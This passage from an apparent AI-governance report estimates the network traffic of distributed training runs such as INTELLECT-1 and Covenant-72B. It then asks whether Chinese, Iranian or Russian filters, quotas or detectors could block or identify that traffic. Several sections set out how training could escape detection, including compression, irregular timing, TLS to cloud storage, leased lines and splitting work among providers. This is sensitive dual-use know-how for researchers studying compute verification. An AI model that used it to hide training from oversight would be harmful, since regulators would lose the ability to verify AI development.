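A model's parameter count is a poor measure of how much training it received. The Orion-100B training run lasted about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens, and Cruz describes it as a demonstration that the system works. Covenant-72B has fewer parameters but processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many.

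The compression figures that developers publish are also hard to compare. Jaghouar and colleagues advertise a 400-fold saving, which combines a 100-fold saving from exchanging data only every 100 steps with a 4-fold saving from sending one byte per number instead of four. The 146-fold figure for Covenant-72B covers only the compression of each exchange. If we also count its 30 steps between exchanges, the saving is more than 4,000-fold.

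### Checking the reported figures

For INTELLECT-1, the formula and the measurements agree. Passing 10 gigabytes around a ring of 14 machines requires each machine to send 18.6 gigabytes per exchange. When the run spanned three continents, the median exchange took 469 seconds, which implies about 320 megabits per second, less than the slowest link speed in the INTELLECT-1 report. Within the United States, the median was 103 seconds. Over a full cycle of training and exchange, a machine in the global ring would send an average of 54 megabits per second, which would nearly fill a typical upload connection day and night.

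The figures for Covenant-72B are less consistent with each other. Its compression method divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. A participant keeps the rest and adds most of it to the next round. Each change sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so a participant uploads about 2 gigabytes per exchange for 72 billion parameters. Each participant also downloads updates from up to 19 others, which adds up to about 37 gigabytes.

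Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, over links of at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. But at those speeds the upload alone would take 143 seconds and the download ten minutes. A participant would have to download at more than 4 gigabits per second to finish in 70 seconds. The links may have been faster than stated, or some of the transfer may have overlapped with training. The data volumes are probably more reliable than the link speeds, because they follow from the method's settings.

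The training text adds little data by comparison. A Covenant-72B participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, which is less than 50 megabytes at four bytes per token.

We can estimate Pluralis-8B's traffic from the run's throughput. The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second, or 41 texts of 4,096 tokens, and about 15 machines shared the work at each of the model's middle stages. For each text, a machine receives three sets of compressed activations and sends two. At that rate, each machine sends about 37 megabits per second and receives about 56. Avraham and colleagues allowed for 113 to 186 megabits per second because the machines also need capacity for a short burst when they average their parameters. They admitted only contributors with download speeds of at least 200 megabits per second.

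### Training beside streaming and backup

The following table compares these estimates with two ordinary heavy uses of a connection, high-definition video and an initial backup. It assumes that the video runs at a typical 5 megabits per second and that the backup is one terabyte, uploaded at 100 megabits per second.

| Flow at one site | Sent | Received | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, global ring | 580 GB a day | 580 GB a day | 50% |
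| Covenant-72B, 20 participants | 130 GB a day | 2.5 TB a day | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B, middle stage | 400 GB a day | 600 GB a day | 40% |
| Three hours of high-definition video | Very little | 7 GB | About 1% |
| First cloud backup | 1 TB in 22 hours | Very little | About 99% |

All three runs move far more data than a household that streams video. A 4K stream at 15 megabits per second, playing around the clock, would use only 160 gigabytes a day. A large backup can match a training site's upload for a day, but later backups usually contain only the files that have changed. By contrast, INTELLECT-1 ran for 42 days and Pluralis-8B for 40, and Covenant-72B's token count and round length imply about 80 days.

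The share of a site's traffic that is upload depends on how the sites exchange updates. In a ring, each site sends as much as it receives, which is unusual for a home connection. Covenant-72B's participants instead each upload their update once to cloud storage and download everyone else's, so their traffic resembles that of a heavy downloader.

The timing of the traffic also varies. The INTELLECT-1 machines trained for 38 minutes and then all sent data at once, typically for two to eight minutes. They repeated this about 30 times a day, less regularly when they were further apart. Some exchanges between continents took twice as long as the median. Covenant-72B had a fixed 20-minute training period in each round. Google's fragments and the activations of Pluralis-8B produce a steadier flow, without long gaps. The runs also sent small messages at fixed intervals. Each INTELLECT-1 machine sent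 one every 2 seconds to report that it was still running, and each Pluralis-8B machine sent one every 30 seconds to renew its entry in a shared directory.

The number of machines that a site exchanges data with also depends on the design:

- A machine in a ring sends its updates to one neighbour and receives them from another. INTELLECT-1 opened several connections between each pair of neighbours to increase the speed, and changed the order of the ring when links slowed down.
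- In Covenant-72B, the participants send and receive updates through a single storage company and never need to connect to each other.
- In Decoupled DiLoCo, each site normally exchanges data only with a central synchroniser.
- In Pluralis-8B, 745 coordinating programs passed activations between the machines. A contributor could therefore exchange data with hundreds of them, although several may have shared an address.

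A long training run can involve many connections. The sites in Covenant-72B made separate transfers to and from storage in each round, and Pluralis-8B's contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A machine that joins late also has to download the current state of the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes in INTELLECT-1 while the other machines paused training.

The same volumes are much less unusual between data centres. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. In a simulation with eight data centres, exchanging data at every step needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84, or about 9 terabytes a day if the flow is constant. A company that copies a 10-terabyte archive from one data centre to another every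 day sends slightly more.

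## Would a national filter catch training traffic?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that sent training traffic through a national filter, so any answer is an inference from how each filter has treated other traffic and how much data training runs have moved.

Suppose the ten-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is trained at two sites, one inside the filtering country and one abroad. Each site sends 10 gigabytes every 40 minutes, or 33 megabits per second on average. The sites could send the data over TLS, as programs normally do when they use cloud storage. They could also use a VPN such as WireGuard, as INTELLECT-1 did, or a fully encrypted protocol over TCP.

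### The example run at each filter

China's randomness test would not have blocked the run over TLS, which it exempted, or over WireGuard, which uses UDP. Only a fully encrypted TCP connection to an affected hosting company would have faced the 26.3% chance of a block. If the site in China opened one connection per exchange, it would average 0.263/0.737, or about 0.36, blocks for each successful connection. Each block lasted up to three minutes, so the average delay would be about one minute in every 40. Opening eight connections at once to raise the speed would be much worse, because all eight would pass only 9% of the time and a single block would stall the rest.

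In 2022 the GFW sent about one probe for every 240 random-looking connections. At 36 connections a day, the first probe would arrive after about a week on average, and a 40-day run would almost certainly receive one. A training program that stays silent, or that resets the connection after a fixed number of bytes, can resemble a proxy, so the GFW might block the server by mistake without detecting that it was training a model.

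A state could probe a run that admits strangers more directly, by joining it. In a run like Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B, it could probably collect the addresses of other participants, or of the storage they used, and look for them in its own traffic records. A match would be strong evidence of training, but this method would not work on a private run.

Tests of packet size and timing mostly examine the start of a connection, which is a small part of a 10-gigabyte exchange of almost 7 million packets. If the developer used OpenVPN without disguise, a filter that tested for it would probably flag the connection, but the filter could not distinguish a tunnel carrying model updates from one carrying a company's email.

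Over TLS, the run would have passed Iran's 2020 filter, but the 2026 shutdowns would have blocked it unless the site had approved access. The two sites could have kept training separately during the 86-day shutdown, but their copies of the model would have diverged.

Russia's limit of 16 kilobytes per connection would have stopped the run if an affected company hosted the foreign site. One exchange would need 625,000 connections, or 260 every second for 40 minutes. With 100-fold compression, it would still need 6,250 connections. If the limit also covered Cloudflare's storage service, which Covenant-72B used for its updates, nobody in Russia could have taken part in such a run in June 2025 without getting around the filter.

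| Filter | Blocked? | Slowed? | Identified as training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFW randomness test, 2021–2023 | Not over TLS or UDP; for minutes at a time if fully encrypted over TCP to an affected host | About a minute per exchange in the last case | No |
| Active probing | Possibly, if the server resembles a proxy | No | No, unless the state joins an open run |
| Packet size and timing | Possibly, if the run uses a recognisable tunnel | Possibly, for the same reason | No known filter has a test for it |
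| Iran's protocol filter, 2020 | Not over TLS | No | No |
| Iran's shutdowns, 2026 | Yes, without approval | — | No |
| Russia's 16-kilobyte limit, 2025 | Yes, to affected hosts | — | No |
| Russia's proposed quotas | Unclear; the plans so far mention fees and a cap | Possibly, above the cap | No, but the site would stand out as a heavy user |

The table applies only if the state has not already blocklisted one of the sites. It covers only rules that researchers or journalists have documented, and an operator could add a rule for long, heavy flows without outsiders noticing for some time.

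Slowing a training run's traffic can be almost as effective as blocking it. At 150 kilobits per second, the limit Russia imposed on Twitter in 2021, an exchange of 10 gigabytes would take about six days. With 100-fold compression, it would still take 89 minutes, more than twice the time between exchanges.

A simulation suggests that slower links would raise a developer's hardware costs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cheapest hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, spread over sites with at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips each. With 100 megabits per second per site, the developer needs 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. At 30 megabits per second, it needs 168 sites and $119 million, and at 10 it needs 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion. The simulator is based on experiments with models of at most 16 billion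 parameters, so the larger figures are extrapolations.

Rahman considers bandwidth caps impractical because developers could buy faster connections. This objection applies if the subscriber's contract sets the speed, but a filter in the network can slow a flow regardless of the line's speed. The filter would have to identify the flow or slow a whole class of traffic that includes it.

### How long a quota would last

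The example run would use up the 15 gigabytes a month in Russia's spring proposal after one and a half exchanges, or about an hour at its average rate. If the developer compressed the data 100-fold, that would take about four days.

These figures count only the data the site sends. With two sites, each receives as much as it sends, so a quota that counts both directions would run out twice as fast. The uncompressed run would then reach 15 gigabytes before completing its first exchange.

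| Monthly limit | Uncompressed, one direction | Uncompressed, both directions | Compressed 100-fold, one direction | Compressed 100-fold, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GB of foreign traffic (proposed in spring 2026) | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 4.2 days | 2.1 days |
| 50 GB of foreign traffic on 5G (under discussion) | 3.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 14 days | 7 days |
| 3 TB of any traffic (Dom.ru's rule) | 8.3 days | 4.2 days | Never reached | Never reached |

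A training run can continue after reaching a limit. If Dom.ru's reduced speed of 50 megabits per second applies in each direction, an exchange takes 27 minutes. This fits into the 40 minutes between exchanges if the sites keep training during the transfer. If training has to stop, and an exchange previously took 4 of the 40 minutes, each round grows from 40 to 63 minutes.

Under the spring proposal, a developer could have paid for the excess. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Planned VPN Traffic Charges Hit by Technical Delays* (2026) cites an average price of 150 roubles, or $2, per gigabyte. At that price, a month of uncompressed sending would cost about 1.6 million roubles, or $21,600, and twice that if operators counted both directions. With 100-fold compression, the monthly bill for sending would be about $190. The equipment that Cruz estimated for one Covenant-72B participant costs $36,000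 a month to rent, so a developer who can afford the hardware could probably afford the fee.

The quotas may also miss training sites, because a site would normally use a fixed line, which only the national cap proposed in October appears to cover. The 5G plan would reach even fewer machines than the spring plan, since 5G in Russia works only on Android devices, according to Meduza's *Russia weighs charging heavy 5G users for international data* (2026).

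A quota wouldn't identify training. Meduza's *Russia blocks VPN access to major platforms* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry would not try to distinguish VPN traffic from other foreign traffic. But the traffic counts could still be used to rank home subscribers by foreign traffic, and the uncompressed example would be near the top because it sends 10.8 terabytes a month, 720 times the limit proposed in spring.

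### Why training might go unnoticed

If training traffic uses TLS, the server name that a filter reads may belong to a large cloud company. A country cannot block all TLS traffic without breaking the web for its users.

The volume is also small for a national network. *Интернет-трафик в России в 2026 году вырастет на 20%* (2026) ("Internet traffic in Russia will grow by 20% in 2026") gives a peak of 9.4 terabits per second at MSK-IX, an exchange point where Russian networks pass data to one another. The example run averages less than 0.0004% of that in each direction, so an operator who watched only the totals would not see it.

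Ordinary copying between company data centres already reaches the volumes of a training run, and training across data centres may become routine too. In *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, a draft by Huawei engineers for the internet's standards body, Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) expect providers to cooperate across data centres to train and serve models, and treat the resulting traffic as an engineering problem. As more companies do this, a link that carries model updates will stand out less.

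*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates training by large companies across their own data centres from training by communities over the internet. The comparison with business traffic fits company training much better, because a volunteer's home connection has no nightly archive transfers that could mask the training traffic.

Several writers on AI governance expect training over the internet to blend in with other traffic. Rahman puts the traffic per site at under 40 megabits per second, even for runs above 10²⁵ operations, and notes that the average American household connection is faster, at 310 megabits per second down and 57 up. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the bandwidth profile of each machine in low-communication training indistinguishable from that of other workloads.

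Rahman compares a site's traffic with a household's capacity, which households rarely fill. A site that sent 40 megabits per second around the clock would upload 432 gigabytes a day, or 13 terabytes a month, and would pass Dom.ru's threshold for heavy users within a week. The claim in *Beyond Training* is plausible for a company's data centre but not for a home connection unless the developer compresses the updates much further.

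Developers can also change how their traffic looks. Rahman argues that a site with spare bandwidth could make its traffic irregular without slowing the training, because the processors wouldn't have to wait for the network. Nobody has tested this against a detector. It would weaken any method that relies on a fixed rhythm, but it would not reduce the total amount of traffic.

### What would still give it away

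Encryption leaves four features of the example run exposed, and developers can change some more cheaply than others.

Volume is the hardest feature to change, because the sites need the data. But compression can greatly reduce it. With 100-fold compression, the example run sends 3.6 gigabytes a day, less than three hours of high-definition video. Compression may make the model slightly worse or require more computing. Rahman's simulator assumes that 150-fold compression reduces computing efficiency by 1%, based on results from Covenant-72B.

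Only some training designs, such as INTELLECT-1's ring, have an unusually high share of upload traffic, while Covenant-72B's participants looked more like heavy downloaders. Servers, cameras and backup programs also upload heavily.

Regular timing can be a strong clue if the developer doesn't try to avoid it. A burst every 40 minutes gives 36 evenly spaced events a day, or 252 in a week of records. But many ordinary programs also run on a schedule, including backups and software that copies databases. Methods that spread the exchange over the whole training period produce no bursts.

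Repeated traffic with the same peers may be a stronger sign of training, since few households exchange hundreds of gigabytes with the same foreign machine for weeks. This is less useful if all participants use one storage company, because many unrelated customers also contact that company.

Combining these features would narrow the search but probably not be enough to identify the training sites. Suppose 100,000 organisations in a country make large scheduled transfers and ten sites take part in training. A test that catches all ten sites and wrongly flags 1% of the organisations would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. That is too inaccurate for automatic blocking, but investigators could check the 1,010 candidates by other means, such as electricity use, customer records and visits.

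A state could also stop international training, along with other traffic, without identifying it, if it accepted as much damage as Russia's 16-kilobyte limit or Iran's shutdowns caused. The damage would be greatest for a state that wants its own companies to train models with partners abroad.

### Experiments that recognise training in network data

Researchers have identified training from network records, but in places where they could see far more than a national filter does. The largest example is *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system that has monitored a large training platform since October 2024. The platform's operators rent out processors without knowing which jobs their customers run, so the system works out the jobs from records of each transfer's start time, sender, receiver, size and duration, without reading the contents.

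1. It groups processors that exchange data, because processors in different jobs do not communicate.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, using the operator's map of the data centre.
3. It measures the gaps between transfers to find where one training step ends and the next begins.
4. It looks at the sizes. Transfers that are all the same size carry activations between parts of a model, and transfers of varying sizes average gradients between copies.

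From one minute of records, the system correctly found 19 training jobs on 2,880 processors. In five jobs with 1,024 processors each, it also told the two kinds of transfer apart without error.

A national filter could record the same fields for each flow, but the method depends on knowing that the machines belong to a training platform, so it can separate training jobs from one another but not from video calls or backups. On a national network, its first step would merge everyone who used the same cloud company into one group. The timing would also differ, because a minute of records covers many training steps inside a data centre, while the example run exchanges data only once every 40 minutes.

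Two other experiments studied federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) recorded the traffic between programs on a single computer and classified it by type of model. Their best classifier identified all 23 test recordings correctly, but it only had to distinguish image models from sequence models.

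*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea over Wi-Fi, with three different devices and an observer at the wireless access point. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.98 when the test contained only kinds of model it had been trained on. The score was between 0.88 and 0.91 when the test also contained unfamiliar kinds. The classifier worked best on recordings of roughly four to seven minutes and was less accurate on longer ones. Recordings of that length suit small models that send updates often, but they would usually miss the example run's exchanges altogether.

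The same team then slowed the traffic it had recognised. When the server waited for every device and one device got only a third of the bandwidth it needed, image models took 109% longer to reach their target accuracy and sequence models took 20% longer. This is evidence that a censor can damage training by slowing one participant, although the models were far smaller than language models.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compared training with inference, the everyday use of a finished model, in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. On two machines with two processors each, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Exchanging updates only every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, reduced total training traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They propose capping traffic between machines at 1 megabyte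 per second and conclude that this limit withstands basic attempts to get around it, including DiLoCo.

That conclusion depends heavily on compression. The example run averages 4.2 megabytes per second uncompressed, about four times the proposed cap, but 42 kilobytes per second when compressed 100-fold. Image generation in the experiment reached bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second. A monitor that measured only average rates would not distinguish the compressed run from permitted use.

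Research on other encrypted traffic also gives reason for caution about high laboratory scores. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) reviewed machine-learning classifiers for encrypted traffic in *SoK* and found that most of them had used unencrypted traffic, because they relied on old data sets. None of the experiments on AI training traffic measured how often ordinary internet traffic would set off a false alarm at national scale.

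### Power as a comparison

Researchers have had firmer results detecting training from electricity use than from internet traffic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training steps in a facility's total power draw. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

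The rhythm of power use follows the computation, so changing it means changing the training. The developer chooses the timing of network exchanges, and Rahman's argument implies that changing it may have almost no downside. But a power meter needs access to the building, while a network filter can monitor every line in the country, including those of undeclared sites.

### Where the filter stands

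Much of the training traffic may never reach a filter. China's border system would miss traffic between two sites inside the country, although the provincial governments that Geedge works for might inspect it. Russia's devices could inspect domestic traffic, but their known rules mainly target names, destinations and protocols that training traffic would not ordinarily match.

A quota would also depend on how the state defines foreign traffic. If an exchange between two Russian sites travelled through another country, a quota based on addresses would count it as domestic, but one based on routes would not. The Moscow Times reports that traffic to a foreign company can stay inside Russia, because companies such as Google run servers there. A training site that stored its updates on such a server might not use any of its foreign quota.

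A developer with enough money could avoid filters on public routes by leasing private lines, as proxy sellers in China reportedly do. But the carrier would have a contract, the address at each end and a record of the line's capacity. Epoch AI considers sites that share a dedicated fibre network easy to track for similar reasons. The supply of such lines also depends on the state. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Russia made mobile operators sign a pledge not to expand their links with Europe.

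If the sites rent their processors, the cloud company can notice training more easily than a filter can. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that these companies already collect data on their clients' computing use and network traffic. But each company sees only its own part of a run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could divide the work among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. Transformer suggests that providers share information with the government to prevent this, but a foreign provider may have no duty to tell the filtering state anything.

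### Proposals to detect training from its traffic

Most proposals to detect training through network data come from people who want to verify limits on AI development, not from censors. They usually place the monitor inside a known data centre:

- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps on the connections of AI processors or servers. Each tap might see between 100 gigabytes and 1 terabyte per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds or less, so the taps would keep only random samples.
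- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Its design focuses on answers to customers of AI services.
- Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing processors into small groups and slowing each group's outside traffic to a level that allows inference but makes training large new models uneconomic. Lucid Computing sells technology of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

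*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers communication limits promising but judges that many other summary measures, such as power draw or bandwidth use, are easy to fake, for instance by running training 20% slower. The power study suggests that some of these measures are harder to fake than the 2025 paper judges. All these schemes also require the owner to let a monitor in, and a hidden site would have no monitor.

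Most writers who consider monitoring a network from outside doubt that it would reveal training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls external traffic a weak signal, because gradient exchanges stay on a data centre's internal network and the operator can conceal the rest. That reasoning applies to training at one site. If a developer splits a run between sites, the exchanges between them cross external links, where a filter can count them, so distributed training is harder to hide than training in one place.

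Rahman considers distributed training and still rates monitoring by internet providers "very low" in effectiveness against both states and private developers. The rating is a judgment about a developer who is actively hiding, and Rahman tested no detectors. Rahman says more research is needed to find out whether any method would work, and in the meantime recommends measures that do not depend on traffic: a register of AI chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and a reporting threshold based on memory as well as computing power.
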